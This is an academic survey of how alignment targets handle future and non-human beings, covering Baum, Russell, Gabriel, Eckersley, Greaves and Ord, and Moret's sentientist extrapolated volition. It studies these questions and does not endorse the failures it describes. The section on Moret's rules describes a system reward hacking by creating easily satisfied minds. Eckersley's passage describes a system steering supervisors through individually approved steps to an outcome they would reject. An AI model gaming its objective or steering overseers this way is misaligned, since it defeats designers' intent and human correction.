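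Measuring people's views requires choosing between those they hold now and those they would reach after reflection. Baum doubts that reflection always improves them. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that bringing people into existence can harm them but cannot benefit them, and that humanity should therefore die out. If reflection led most living people to this view, an AI pursuing a target that gave standing only to the living would end the human race, and no future person's views would count against it.

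Aggregation may be harder still, because future people are so numerous and anyone can copy a digital mind. Baum notes that excluding digital minds just because they would win the vote resembles the exclusion of the black majority in apartheid South Africa. The comparison is strong for minds that already exist but weaker for copies not yet made, since a person who could gain votes by making copies would have a strong incentive to do so.

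Baum's discussion of "posthumans", people whom technology has radically enhanced, shows how a decision about standing can be self-confirming. Suppose most humans, even after reflection, would rather nobody became posthuman. If only humans have standing, the system prevents posthumans from existing, so none can object. If posthumans have standing in advance, the system weighs their wish to exist against the humans' preference and may create them. They would then probably be glad that it counted them. Neither result gives independent evidence that the designers chose correctly.

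Baum concludes that the choice between social views and a fixed ethical theory often matters less than the choice of who counts. He cites a study in which the fuel efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13 per cent depending on their programming. A car programmed to take future generations into account may drive efficiently to limit its emissions, whether the aim is to follow their views or to promote their welfare. Baum's conclusion seems right when later people would want what is good for them, such as a stable climate. The two approaches could still lead to different results for beings designed to be satisfied with very little.

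### Can a process correct its own starting point?

Baum says designers cannot "let the AI figure it out". Coherent extrapolated volition seems to be a counterexample, because the extrapolated wishes can replace the whole process, including the base, which is the set of people whose wishes are extrapolated.

Baum accepts that a process can reconsider such matters, but he points out that the designers' setup determines how. He is right that somebody has to choose the starting point, but that choice need not decide the result. If every reasonable starting point led to the same final rules, designers could pick any of them and do little harm.

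Whether this happens depends on why the members disagree. Suppose a base of 100 people must decide by majority whether to admit 50 outsiders. If 60 members oppose them because of a factual mistake, extrapolation should correct the mistake, and the outsiders join. If the 60 would still oppose them with full information, the outsiders stay out. But if the designers had included the outsiders from the beginning, all 50 would presumably have voted to stay, and with the other 40 members they would have had 90 of the 150 votes. Both arrangements are stable, so the designers' initial choice determines which one lasts.

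Men eventually voted for women's suffrage, which gives some hope that an exclusive group will correct itself. But women could campaign, strike and argue with the men in their own families. Unborn people cannot, and a system might make irreversible decisions before anyone speaks up for them.

Before letting the system act, designers could test how much the starting point matters by running the extrapolation from several bases, such as living adults, all living humans, and living humans plus a forecast of the next century's population, though they would still have to choose which bases to try. Baum's problem would matter little in practice if the results agreed, and if they differed, the designers would at least know that they were making an ethical choice.

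### Russell on preferences that reach into the future

Russell wants machines to realise human preferences, which raises the question of whose preferences count. *Human Compatible* (2019) says that a person's preferences cover everything they might care about, "arbitrarily far into the future" (quoted in Wikiwand's *Human Compatible*). Such preferences can include concern for later generations, but the person who holds them may well be alive now. Russell goes further in a *New York Times* article from the same year, where he writes that the objectives machines should serve are in all eight billion living people "and in generations yet unborn" (Russell 2019). Read literally, this gives unborn people preferences that count in their own right.

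The unborn have not yet done anything a machine could learn from, but Russell interprets human behaviour broadly. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he includes everything people have written and every film and television programme they have made. A machine could learn from these records which wants have stayed much the same over the centuries and which have changed. It could predict with confidence that people in 2226 will want to avoid radiation sickness, but its predictions about their religion, politics and the kinds of families they will want would be much less certain.

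In Russell's design, uncertainty about preferences is a safety feature because it gives a machine a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off. People living in 2226 cannot give permission now. The closest substitute may be to favour choices they could still reverse, such as storing the waste where they could retrieve it.

### Weighted sums and a changing population

A machine that serves many people also needs a way to combine their preferences. In slides for a talk, Russell (2019) cites a result by the economist John Harsanyi. The result is that when everyone has the same beliefs about the future, a policy maximises a weighted sum of people's preferences if no other policy would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

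This works for a fixed group. When a choice changes the size of the population, designers also have to decide what score to give a person who never exists. In the waste example, the sound store leads to 1,000 people with 10 units of welfare each, and the cheap one to 1,200 people with 9 each. Suppose that 1,000 people would live either way and that everyone has equal weight. If never existing scores 0, the cheap store wins, as it does on the total view. If it scores 5, the 200 people who never exist under the sound store add 1,000 units to its total, and it wins by 11,000 to 10,800. Harsanyi's sum doesn't determine the score, and people's behaviour is unlikely to reveal it, since nobody has ever chosen from the position of someone who might not exist.

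When people have different beliefs about the future, the weights can change. Russell mentions his work with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai, in which people gain weight in proportion to how well their predictions turn out. Suppose two people start with equal weight, and one gives the store a 10 per cent chance of leaking while the other gives it 60 per cent. If it leaks, their weights become about 14 and 86 per cent. Each could accept this rule in advance because each expects to be right. The people harmed by the leak have made no predictions, so the rule does not settle their weight. Designers might assign them the system's own forecast, but that would be one more decision made on their behalf.

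Russell also suggests giving no weight to preferences that come from sadism, pride or envy. This would partly address Yudkowsky's example of a majority that permits torture, because nobody's pleasure in creating victims would count in favour of creating them. But it would not address indifference. If someone created suffering minds as a by-product of a profitable project, the creator's wish for profit would keep its full weight, and the victims would be protected only if others cared about them or if the victims themselves had standing.

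### Gabriel's question about those not yet born

Gabriel raises the issue while considering whether AI should promote people's interests. He points out that designers would first need principles for deciding whose interests count, and asks whether those of people not yet born should be included. He doesn't give a complete answer, but he is sympathetic to including them and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that people matter equally "regardless of their temporal location". He also prefers a target based on moral values, partly because it can take account of unborn people's claims.

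Since people disagree about values, Gabriel looks for fair ways to choose the principles AI should follow. He considers principles that people around the world already share, such as human rights, and methods for combining individual views. He agrees with Baum, though, that these methods seem unable to settle who has standing. Like Hibbard, he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people today may be making serious moral mistakes without realising it.

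His other option is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel does not apply it to future generations, but it is easy to extend to them. People who also did not know when they would live would have a strong reason to reject a policy that benefits one generation but greatly harms the next.

The extension gives conflicting answers when the policy affects how many people will exist. Someone who is certain to exist, but doesn't know as whom, would choose the sound store, which gives everyone 10 units instead of 9. Someone who knows only that they are one of the 1,200 people who might exist would have a 1,000 in 1,200 chance of a life worth 10 under the sound store, and would otherwise never live. If never living counts as 0, the sound store's expected value is about 8.3, so they would choose the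 cheap store and its certain 9. Designers would have to decide whether merely possible people belong behind the veil before they could use it to choose between the stores.

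## Impossibility theorems and learned objectives, 2017 to 2020

Eckersley argued in 2019 that learning from people how to score a person who never exists does not avoid the impossibility theorems of population ethics. A system could observe how people choose between populations and infer the trade-offs they make, so its designers would not have to agree on a theory. But a learned score for every outcome is still a complete ranking, so it violates at least one condition of each theorem.

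### Fitting scores to judgements that form a cycle

The proof of Arrhenius's four-condition theorem uses four populations:

- A: ten people at a welfare of 100
- B: ten people at 101 and 990 at 1
- C: 1,000 people at 2
- D: 1,000 people at 3

The conditions favour B over A, C over B, D over C, and A over D, which brings the comparison back to where it began. (Only the judgement about D and C has to be strict. The others allow ties.)

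Engineers often train AI systems with a reward model, a program that learns to score outputs from people's choices between pairs of them. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that people choose *x* over *y* with probability

$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}$$

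where *r* is the score. Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen.

Suppose supervisors compare each of the four pairs 100 times. They are almost unanimous about egalitarian dominance, and 80 per cent of their answers support each of the other conditions. The best-fitting scores give these results:

| Condition | Judgement | Answers in favour | Model's prediction |
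|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance addition | B over A | 80% | 45% |
| Inequality aversion | C over B | 80% | 45% |
| Egalitarian dominance | D over C | 99% | 64% |
| Quality | A over D | 80% | 45% |

The model ranks D first, followed by A, B and C. It keeps egalitarian dominance but reverses the other three judgements, each of which had the support of 80 per cent of answers. More answers in the same proportions would not change this, because the differences between scores must add up to zero around the cycle. If egalitarian dominance had also had only 80 per cent support, all four scores would be equal, and 1,000 people at 2 would score the same as 1,000 people at 3.

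Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model can represent people's preferences only if those preferences contain no "Condorcet cycle", a loop in which a majority prefers each option to the next. They also show that cycles become almost certain as the number of options grows, but they assume that people's rankings are partly random, and judgements about populations may be more orderly. The better reason to expect cycles here is that many people find each of the four conditions convincing.

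Supervisors might change their minds after reflection and accept the repugnant conclusion. Their answers would then be consistent, and the learned score would break the quality condition because they had decided to give it up. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a decision into a system while people disagree so much. But any complete ranking gives up something. In the example, the fitting procedure gave up three conditions without anyone deciding that it should. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make a similar point about combining people's views in general: it moves the moral choices somewhere else, often where they are harder to see. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Baum who wrote about standing.)

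### Why one open comparison is not enough

Eckersley's own solution is to let the objective be uncertain. One way is to use a partial order, which can rank one outcome above another, rank them equal, or leave them unranked. However, Eckersley proved that a system cannot keep three of the four judgements and leave only A and D unranked.

Suppose the system accepts that B is at least as good as A, that C is at least as good as B, and that D is better than C. Since "better than" is transitive, D is better than A. So the system has ranked A and D after all, and in the order that quality forbids. The same thing happens with any other pair, because the remaining judgements always link its two members. In a cycle of *n* outcomes, accepting all but one of the judgements gives

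$$w_1 \le w_2 \le \dots \le w_n$$

and therefore *w*₁ ≤ *w*ₙ, which settles the comparison that was supposed to stay open. Unless the system breaks a condition outright, it has to leave at least two comparisons open.

Eckersley mentions Broome's vague neutral level as a plausible example. Suppose the neutral level, which a life must exceed to improve the world, is somewhere between 0 and 5, and the system ranks one population above another only if it scores higher at every level in that range. At a level of 0, the scores of A, B, C and D are 1,000, 2,000, 2,000 and 3,000. At a level of 5, they are 950, −3,000, −3,000 and −2,000. D scores higher than C and C ties with B at every level in the range, but A moves from last place at 0 to first at 5. The system therefore still satisfies inequality aversion and egalitarian dominance, but leaves open the comparisons covered by dominance addition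 and quality.

Eckersley states his result in terms of conditions, but the proof concerns comparisons between populations. Dominance addition requires only that population B is not worse than population A, which holds if the two are unranked. With that wording, only the quality condition is in doubt, even though more than one comparison is unresolved.

### A minimum chance of breaking a condition

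A system could instead assume that some complete ranking is correct and assign probabilities to the candidates. Eckersley proved that if a theorem has a cycle of *n* conditions, at least one of them has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken. Every ranking breaks at least one condition, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, which would be impossible if all *n* were below 1/*n*. For the four-condition theorem, this minimum is 1/4.

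Eckersley reaches the same figure by working with pairs. If each judgement holds with probability *z*, the chance that all but the last hold is at least 1 − (*n* − 1)(1 − *z*). Whenever they do, the last one fails, so

$$1-z \;\ge\; 1-(n-1)(1-z), \quad\text{which gives}\quad 1-z \ge \tfrac{1}{n}.$$

A system can reach this minimum by giving a probability of 1/4 to each of the rankings DCBA, ADCB, BADC and CBAD, ordered from best to worst. Each ranking breaks exactly one condition. A designer who is certain of egalitarian dominance can drop CBAD, which breaks that condition, but at least one of the other conditions then fails with a probability of 1/3 or more. A theorem with more conditions has a lower minimum, but at least one condition is still certain to fail.

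Designers can also use the result to check a learned model. Suppose a model assigns 90 per cent confidence to each of the four judgements. The four chances of error then add up to only 40 per cent, so no set of probabilities over rankings could produce those confidence levels. Eckersley points out that a system that acted on them would have contradictory preferences.

### What pooling living people's preferences commits designers to

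In a footnote, Eckersley raises a different worry about value learning, that designers who pool the preferences of existing agents may already have committed themselves to something closer to a person-affecting view. His example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind Russell's assistance games. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that the standard version has only one human. Pooling is an extra step, so whether it commits designers to such a view depends on how they pool preferences and what those preferences are about.

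If living people care only about their own welfare, Eckersley is right. The result is close to what Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, call presentism, the view that people who do not yet exist when a decision is made have no moral value in it. They distinguish this from necessitarianism, which counts everyone who will exist whatever the decision. If the same future people will live near a nuclear waste store whichever tank the system uses, necessitarianism counts the harm a leak would do them, but pooled self-interest gives it no weight. Pooled self-interest is also a dictatorship of the present, because nothing that happens after the last current member dies affects the ranking.

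The objection is weaker if living people have altruistic preferences. If every living person wanted the greatest total welfare for everyone who will ever live, pooling their preferences would produce the total view, which is not person-affecting in the relevant sense. Future people's welfare would then count in full, even though they would still have no say.

When some people are altruistic and others are not, the result depends on how the system compares the strength of their preferences. Suppose a policy takes one unit of welfare from each of 100 living people and gives one unit each to 1,000 people who will live later. Ninety of the living care only about themselves, and ten care about everyone equally. If the system measures preferences in units of welfare, each altruist counts a net gain of 900, so the policy wins by 9,000 to 90. If the system instead gives everyone the same total influence,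 the policy loses by 90 to 10.

### When an unlikely theory decides

The same problem arises for a system that is unsure which moral theory is correct. Greaves and Ord examine a rule called expected moral value, which multiplies the value each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is correct, then adds up the results. They prefer this to following the most probable theory, which might have only a 10 per cent probability and recommend something all the others condemn.

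Suppose a million people have a welfare of 10, and a system can add another million with a welfare of 2. It gives the total view a probability of 10 per cent and the average view 90 per cent. On the total view, adding the people is a gain of 2 million. On the average view it is a loss of 4, because average welfare falls from 10 to 6. If a unit means the same on both views, the expected change in value is

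$$0.1\times 2{,}000{,}000-0.9\times 4\approx 199{,}996.$$

The system adds the people, even though it is 90 per cent confident that this makes the world worse. Adding more people at 2 always increases the gain on the total view, but the loss on the average view never exceeds 8. Greaves and Ord show that the total view "overpowers" its rivals in this way in several kinds of case involving large populations, given any probability above zero.

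The result depends on an exchange rate between the two theories' units, which neither theory provides. One natural approach is to assume that giving every existing person one more unit of welfare is equally good on both views. This raises the total by a million and the average by one, so a unit of average welfare is worth a million units of total welfare. The expected change is then 200,000 minus 3.6 million, so the system does not add the people. Even at this exchange rate, the total view outweighs the average view once the system can add more than 35 million people. But if the system can add only one person and the exchange rate rises with the number already alive, the total view never outweighs the average view. Greaves and Ord's result for adding one person assumes that the exchange rate does not change with the size of the existing population.

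Another approach gives each theory equal influence, for example by making the gap between its best and worst available options the same for every theory. With only two options, the average view then wins by 90 to 10, however many people the system could add. Greaves and Ord find that some versions still allow overpowering, but only in more complicated cases.

They also try realistic figures. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people per century, and people alive now could give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If the total view and a person-affecting view agree about the value of welfare for people now alive, the benefit on the total view is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view. The total view then determines the choice if it is more than about one-hundredth as probable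 as the person-affecting view.

Other theories can have unlimited stakes too. If the 10 per cent in the example were split equally between the total view and a critical-level view with a threshold of 6, their combined effect would be that of a single view with a threshold of 3, which would count against adding people with a welfare of 2. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points to asymmetric views, which give suffering more weight than happiness. Suppose 2 per cent of the added million would have a welfare of −50. A view that counted only suffering would assign a loss of a million units, slightly more than the total view's gain of 960,000. If the two views were equally probable and used the same units, the system would not create the people.

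The average view may also differ less from rival views than the example suggests, because past lives count towards the average. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that it agrees with a critical-level view if the choice leaves enough other lives unaffected.

The impossibility theorems also apply to expected moral value, because it turns the system's uncertainty back into one complete ranking, which must break at least one of their conditions. Greaves and Ord accept that it leads to a version of the repugnant conclusion, in which a large enough population of lives barely above the effective critical level outranks any other. They compare this to a stranger who asks for someone's wallet in exchange for an unlikely but enormous reward. They think such cases may justify changing the rule for tiny probabilities of extreme stakes, but that the extinction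 example is more like buying home insurance. They also concede that someone could reasonably reject the rule because of the overpowering itself.

### How to act on an incomplete ranking

A partial order avoids this problem but may not determine what the system should do. Greaves and Ord leave incomplete rankings out of their analysis because such rankings are so hard to combine with the rest. Eckersley suggests that a system facing unranked options could do nothing, ask people, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to decide between them. He admits that none of these is ideal.

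Treating unranked options as equal can make everyone worse off. On Broome's view with a vague level between 0 and 5, A is unranked against both C and D. A system planning to create D could switch to A and then to C, leaving 1,000 people at 2 instead of 3. It could prevent this by recording the plans it has rejected and refusing any plan worse than one of them. Doing nothing also affects who will exist, since births continue without the system's help.

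Asking people works only if the system can recognise when they can't compare the options. Benavoli and colleagues point out that annotators for language models usually have to pick one of two answers, even if they find them incomparable. They may then choose differently each time and appear irrational. This matters because Benavoli and colleagues also prove that a robot that is certain of what a less than fully rational person wants never gains by deferring to that person. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that learned a single best estimate of a person's preferences never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. An "I can't compare these" button would give the system better information, though the people it consults about A and D may be no more able to compare them than it is.

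Liu and colleagues study a more formal version of random choice, called Nash learning from human feedback. It models the chance that people prefer one option to another, rather than giving each option a score. Two copies of the system then compete to produce the option people prefer. Suppose 80 per cent of people hold each of the four judgements in the cycle, and 80 per cent also prefer A to C and D to B. The method then chooses A, B and D a third of the time each, and never C. This may be a good way for a chatbot to reflect a range of opinions over many conversations. It is less attractive for a single irreversible decision about who will exist, because a large majority would prefer another option to whichever one it chose.

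Eckersley suggests that a system that assigns probabilities to rankings could instead take the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. In the example with a million extra people, the 90 per cent probability assigned to the average view would usually be enough, and the system would not add them. This rule has the advantage of needing no exchange rate between theories. But it ignores how much is at stake, so a 10 per cent chance of an enormous loss counts no more than a 10 per cent chance of a trivial one. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on whether stakes can be meaningfully compared between theories.

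Baum and Slavkovik describe systems that first identify the permissible options and then choose among them. Sorting options this way does not require a single score, so designers could forbid some populations without ranking the rest. If no option is permissible, the system could ask a person, put off the decision or take the least objectionable option. This approach may only postpone the difficulty, since Arrhenius found similar paradoxes for theories about which acts are right.

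### Do the hard cases arise in practice?

Most AI systems will never have to choose between ten excellent lives and 1,000 poor ones. A hospital system that schedules scans for a fixed list of patients can use a score that breaks the quality condition without facing a choice where this matters. Eckersley accepts that the stakes are lower for such systems but thinks the same tensions are already present. A system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests makes trade-offs between people's length of life, quality of life and fertility, whether or not its designers intended it to.

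Reward models give another reason for caution. Developers use them to compare responses beyond their training data, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) points out. A model trained only on ordinary cases will therefore also score a population of a trillion digital minds, and a system that searches for high scores may find such cases even if nobody asked about them. Reward models can also fail where no impossibility theorem applies. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes earlier results in which the best-fitting linear model scores option *b* above *a* even though everyone chose *a*. *Enforcing Axioms* extends this to some more flexible models, including simple neural networks. These proofs show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do.

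Eckersley warns that people can easily make a chain of decisions with harmful consequences, so human approval at each stage may not prevent a bad result. Suppose a system starts with A and asks its supervisors to approve the moves to B, C and D one at a time. They agree because each request follows one of the conditions they accept, but they would have refused a direct move from A to D. By the time they notice the problem, they cannot return to A without getting rid of 990 people.

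## Updating the set as beings come into existence, 2023

Supervisors who approve a chain of moves one at a time can end up with 990 people whom nobody consulted, because those people did not exist when the chain began. In a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, Adrià Moret proposed a target that would at least consult them once they existed, which he calls Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The system acts on the extrapolated volitions of all sentient beings alive at the time, adds any newcomers, and then decides again. Hibbard had already suggested updating a list of people, but Moret includes animals and digital minds, and his main aim is to prevent suffering on an enormous scale.

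### Who belongs in the base

A sentient being has experiences that feel good or bad. Moret wants a superintelligent system to fulfil what all such beings, present and future, "would agree that they want" if they had much more time and better conditions for thinking.

Arbital leaves mammals out of the base partly because their welfare may matter less than some people believe. Moret responds to the same uncertainty by instead including any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because some chance of harming a being is worse than none. He thinks almost all humans, animals and possible digital minds pass this test. There is strong evidence that vertebrates and many invertebrates are sentient, and philosophers widely accept that sentience is enough for a being to matter morally and that harm does not matter less just because it happens later.

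The claim about time is the basis for including future beings. It supports giving their suffering full weight, but it does not show that they need a vote before they exist, and Moret's own rule does not give them one.

The proposed system would estimate what a squirrel would want after long reflection by building a model of the squirrel's mind and altering the model, leaving the squirrel as it is. Moret admits that nobody knows what the altered model would prefer, but he argues that people cannot work out their own extrapolated volitions either, and that every sentient being at least wants pleasant experiences and wants to avoid unpleasant ones. He expects only a rough estimate for digital minds that nobody has built yet. His rule mostly avoids the need for one, because the system extrapolates a mind's wishes only once the mind exists. This also answers part of Yudkowsky's case for a base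 of living people, which was that an extrapolation has to start from an actual mind.

### From a base of men to a base of humans

Moret extends his comparison from a base of one chief executive to a base of only men. After enough reflection, men might care about women as much as about themselves, but they might not. A realistic chance that they would neglect women is enough for the argument, and Moret thinks the same risk of neglect counts against a base of only humans.

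Moret also thinks that animals and digital minds have more to fear from humans than women would from men in this example. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and their treatment of farm animals is a bad sign. He asks readers to imagine a world in which men had farmed everyone else, keeping them in misery and killing nearly all of them before adulthood. Anyone in that world would expect much worse from a base of men than we would in ours.

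Factory farming shows what people do now, and extrapolation is supposed to correct some of that. The practice is still evidence, since people have long known that animals feel pain. But most people wish their descendants well, so the comparison with farmed animals gives a weaker reason to count a person born in 2150 than to count a digital mind built that year.

In farming, the treatment of animals also depends closely on decisions about which animals will exist. Farmers breed nearly all of their animals to be farmed. Chickens raised for meat typically live only a few weeks, so hardly any of the chickens people will eat next year have hatched yet.

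### Why the worst outcomes mostly involve new beings

An s-risk is a risk of suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Moret describes several ways in which a system that followed only human volitions might cause or allow it:

- People might spread wildlife to other planets, either because they value life or because they like the scenery. Microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft could have the same effect if they eventually evolved into animals. Moret finds it plausible that suffering outweighs happiness in most wild animals' lives.
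- The system might build huge numbers of subprograms to do its work, and some of them might be able to suffer.
- Researchers might simulate human history or natural environments in enough detail for the simulated people and animals to be conscious.
- Some people might create suffering minds for entertainment.

All of these bring new beings into existence, so the s-risk argument is largely about beings who do not exist yet. Few of them would be biological humans, and Moret gives three reasons why humans are less likely victims even if they are neglected as much as other beings. First, copying a digital mind takes few resources. Second, a population of suffering animals can continue forever if left alone, whereas humans would resist, improve their conditions or stop having children. Third, an animal or a digital mind may be unable to tell anyone that it is in pain.

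Moret does not estimate how likely any of this is, but argues that even a low probability can matter a great deal. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million times as much suffering as the Earth has ever contained amounts to an expected 1,000 times as much. Greaves and Ord hesitate over this kind of reasoning when the probabilities become tiny, but Moret's argument does not depend on tiny probabilities. If there were even a few per cent chance that reflective humans would neglect digital minds, most people who think such minds can suffer would want a safeguard.

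### Two ways to count newcomers

Moret states two rules in words. Let *Bₜ* be the set of beings that exist at time *t*, and let *v_i*(*a*) be how well an action *a* fulfils the extrapolated volition of being *i*. Under the present-base rule, which he defends, the system chooses the action with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{i\in B_t} v_i(a)$$

and then replaces *Bₜ* with the set of beings that exist after the action. Under the future-base rule, which he rejects, it chooses the action with the highest expected value of

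$$\sum_{i\in B_{t+1}(a)} v_i(a)$$

where *Bₜ₊₁*(*a*) is the set of beings that would exist after the action. The set in the second formula depends on *a*, so the system can improve its score by changing who is in it. Adding up volitions is a simplification, since Moret wants the system to look for what they agree on, but it is enough to show the problem.

Suppose ten beings exist. The system can care for them and fulfil each one's volition to a level of 0.9. Or it can create 1,000 digital minds with very simple wishes and spend most of its resources on them. Each new mind would then be fully satisfied, at a level of 1, while the original ten would fall to 0.2.

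| | Care for the ten | Create 1,000 easily pleased minds |
|---|---|---|
| Present-base sum | 9 | 2 |
| Future-base sum | 9 | 1,002 |
| Present-base average | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Future-base average | 0.9 | 0.992 |

The system cares for the ten under the present-base rule but creates the minds under the future-base rule. Moret calls the second result reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. With a sum, eight new minds are enough to change the decision, since 2 + 8 is more than 9. Averaging raises the number required to 71 but does not prevent the reward hacking.

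Designers could try to repair the future-base rule by subtracting a critical level from each being's score. At a level of 0.99, each new mind adds 0.01, but 1,000 of them add 10, which is more than the 7 that the original ten lose. At a level of 1, new minds add nothing, so the system leaves the ten alone. But it would also count the birth of a child with a score of 0.95 as a loss, even if the child was glad to be alive and nobody else was affected.

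Moret says the future-base rule fails because the system decides who comes into existence, regardless of what the present members want. Under his rule, the members decide. He adds that their extrapolated volitions would reflect an understanding of how the target works, including that newcomers will join the base, so the members would avoid creating beings who might take it over.

In the table, the present-base rule works without any such foresight, because creating the minds hurts the ten immediately. Foresight matters when the harm comes later. Suppose creating the minds first raises the ten from 0.9 to 0.91, perhaps because the minds do useful work. Once the minds are members, the system might be able to leave the ten at 0.91 and the minds at 0.5, for a total of 509.1, or drop the ten to 0.2 and raise the minds to 1, for 1,002. It would do the latter. The ten are safe only if the system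 predicts this before it creates the minds and counts the later loss against the early gain. (The same foresight gives members a reason to keep out newcomers who deserve to join.)

### Would s-risks become almost impossible?

Moret argues that once the victims of some vast suffering exist, their wish to be free of it would have enormous weight in the base. He concludes that s-risks from the system's own behaviour "would almost become impossible". He accepts that human volitions might still favour starting something that leads to an s-risk, such as spreading wildlife to other planets, but he expects the system to intervene once the animals exist.

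To see how far this protection goes, suppose the scale now runs below zero, with −1 for a life of severe suffering. The ten beings can gain slightly from a project that creates 1,000 suffering animals.

| | No project | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Each of the 1,000 animals | – | −1 |
| Present-base sum | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Future-base sum | 9.0 | −990.9 |

Under the present-base rule, the system goes ahead with the project. The animals then join the base, and continuing the project scores −990.9. If the system can raise the animals to 0.8 by reducing the ten to 0.85, the total becomes 808.5, so it changes course at once. Moret is right that the suffering would not continue for long if the system can stop it. The ten end up worse off than if the project had never started, so if they foresee the reversal, they may decide against the project unless they can get their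 gain before it happens.

The future-base rule would have prohibited the project from the start. Moret rejects this rule because it rewards creating contented minds, but it does better than his own rule when the new minds would be miserable.

Reversal does nothing about suffering that has already happened. With 1,000 animals and a prompt response, this might be a few days of pain, but with digital minds it could be far more. In one hour, a trillion minds running 1,000 times as fast as human brains would live through a combined 114 billion years or so, more than eight billion people live through in 14 years.

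Some harm also happens too far away for the system to help quickly. Suppose people send microbes to a planet 1,000 light years away, and animals evolve there. The animals join the base when they first exist, and the system may predict roughly when that will be. But if it sends help only then, the help takes at least 1,000 years to arrive. It would send help earlier only if beings who already existed wanted it to, because the animals don't count until they exist.

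The rule may never count beings who live very briefly. Moret proposes that the system update the base after each action. If one action is to run 1,000 minds in a simulation for an hour and then delete them, none of them exist when the system chooses the action or when it next updates. Designers could have the system update continuously so that it could interrupt the simulation. It would then need to extrapolate a new mind's wishes before that mind had suffered much, which may be difficult if the mind runs much faster than a human brain.

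The rule also protects only the beings that the system recognises as sentient. If the system did not recognise its own subprograms as sentient, it would not reverse their suffering, and Moret considers this kind of accident one of the main routes to an s-risk. His test still handles this problem better than a human-only base, because it includes anything with a realistic chance of sentience.

Only those already in the base decide whether to create new beings. Until they are created, the animals in the example count only as far as the ten care about them. Moret objects to this same arrangement when a chief executive is in charge. Moret's base is wider, and existing animals might extend some sympathy to others like them. But a wide base can still be indifferent to beings unlike any of its members, such as a new kind of digital mind.

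### Predators, voters and replacement

Moret answers three objections in his paper, and each answer has a bearing on future beings that he does not fully work out.

Yudkowsky worried that animals' extrapolated wishes might be strange or violent. Moret replies that the victims would be in the extrapolation base too. Their wish to avoid intense suffering is probably the strongest a sentient being can have, so it should easily outweigh a predator's wish to hunt. This reply works well for prey that already exist. But if predators wanted the system to stock a new planet with prey, the wishes of those prey would not count until they existed.

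The next objection is that including animals and digital minds is undemocratic because most people would vote against it. Moret appeals to the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to representation in it. He adds that if someone had chosen the base a few generations ago according to what society found acceptable, they would probably have left out many powerless humans. But the principle seems to require more than his rule provides. A decision to populate a planet with wildlife affects the animals more than anyone, and they get no representation until the system has carried it out. Moret could reply that before the decision there is no definite group of animals to represent. That is a fair point about individuals, but a system could still represent whichever animals there turned out to be.

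Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argued that a system guided by highly extrapolated values would in effect replace humanity with an improved version of it. Moret answers that the system extrapolates models of minds and need not alter anyone's brain. If it did enhance people or animals, it could do so gradually, so that they kept their memories, abilities and relationships and remained the same individuals. He also doubts that well-informed volitions would favour killing all sentient beings and replacing them, which he says nobody seriously defends. However, judging outcomes by the moment-by-moment total of welfare comes close to that view, since replacing beings with equally happy newcomers leaves the total unchanged. The present-base rule itself gives living beings more protection, because their possible replacements have no influence until the living have been overruled, and most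 of the living would presumably oppose being replaced.

### Ants, aliens and other large numbers

When Moret posted the paper online, some readers objected that the smallest creatures would dominate the target. There may be 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for each person. If every sentient being counts equally, human volitions would have almost no effect on it.

Moret addressed this in a passage he cut from the published paper. He suggested weighting each being's interests by the chance that it is sentient, multiplied by the strength its interests would have if it were. Suppose an ant has a 10 per cent chance of being sentient and its interests would be a thousandth as strong as a person's. Each ant then counts for one ten-thousandth of a person, and all the ants together still count for 250 times as much as all the people. This weighting therefore helps only if the numbers are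 much smaller.

The reader who raised the objection also estimated that the resources that support one person could support around ten million ants, and concluded that the system would drive humanity extinct to make room for more ants. This would follow under the future-base rule if the ants were easy to satisfy. It does not follow directly under the present-base rule, which gives no weight to ants that do not exist yet, so the system would replace people with ants only if beings already alive wanted it to. But the ants already alive might want the resources for themselves.

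Moret replied that the system would act on ants' extrapolated volitions, not on what they want now. He agreed that without extrapolation, ants or dust mites might take over the target. But he said an ant's extrapolated volition might be to have far greater mental abilities, which would make competing for crumbs irrelevant. The system would also look for the outcome that best reconciles everybody's volitions. He thought this was unlikely to be human extinction, but still considered the possibility worrying. Later in the discussion, he said the objections had made him less confident that anyone should adopt the proposal.

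Philosophers have since taken up a similar worry. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews three books on the moral standing of animals and machines, at a time when scientists are taking more interest in whether insects are sentient and whether AI systems might soon be.

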